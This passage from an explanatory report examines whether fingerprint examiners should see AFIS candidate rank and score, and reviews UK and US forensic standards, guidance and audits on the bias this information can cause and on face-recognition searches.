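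Neither set of rules, as the regulator describes it, mentions AFIS rank or score. A verifier who does not know the first examiner's conclusion could still see the rank and score in the case file, unless the agency removes them. If the agency sends only hits for verification, the verifier can guess the conclusion, as in the Dutch queue. Adding fillers would hide which print the first examiner had chosen. Sending some exclusions and inconclusive results for verification would make the guess less reliable and could also catch missed matches.

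### What standards and guidance require

The expert group behind the 2012 human factors report decided it could not make a recommendation on whether to hide rank and score. The group included Dror and knew of the field experiment before its publication. It accepted that rank influenced some examiners but could not tell whether this helped or harmed the comparison. It asked only that examiners who use an AFIS understand the meaning and limits of ranks and scores.

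The UK regulator went further in its 2020 guidance. Drawing on a paper by Dror, it warned that examiners come to expect hits near the top of the list, and it named shuffled AFIS lists as one possible solution. But the more detailed list of suitable controls that follows omits shuffling and includes blind verification, limits on case information and better notes. The regulator reissued the guidance that year without a new review of the literature or of current practice.

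More recent British documents deal with other matters. A new version of the regulator's code took effect in October 2025 and changed the rules on checking and reviewing comparisons. The next month, *IDENT 1* (2025), from the police's Forensic Capability Network, gave forces a checklist for accrediting their searches of IDENT1, the national fingerprint system. Forces need procedures for searching, peer review and spot checks, but the checklist does not cover what rank or score information examiners should see.

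According to the *FQSSG Meeting Minutes 17 March 2026* (2026), the Home Office plans to add software that re-ranks the candidates from a search. Members worried that repeated updates would force each bureau to keep revalidating its system. The minutes do not mention the effect on examiners, but a better ranking would put more matches at the top and give examiners more reason to neglect lower-ranked candidates.

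OSAC, which coordinates forensic standards in the United States, has asked for more research on contextual information. Its *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (2025) gives this research medium priority and suggests that the results could support rules on sequential unmasking, in which examiners receive information in stages. The request concerns case information in general and does not single out AFIS ranks or scores.

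Face searches are governed by fewer rules. Stewart and Kukucka describe surprisingly little regulation or standardisation of how police use them. They cite a 2023 federal audit which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained users at seven US agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Training in what a score means would not reach these users unless agencies made it compulsory, but changing the software's default display would affect every search.
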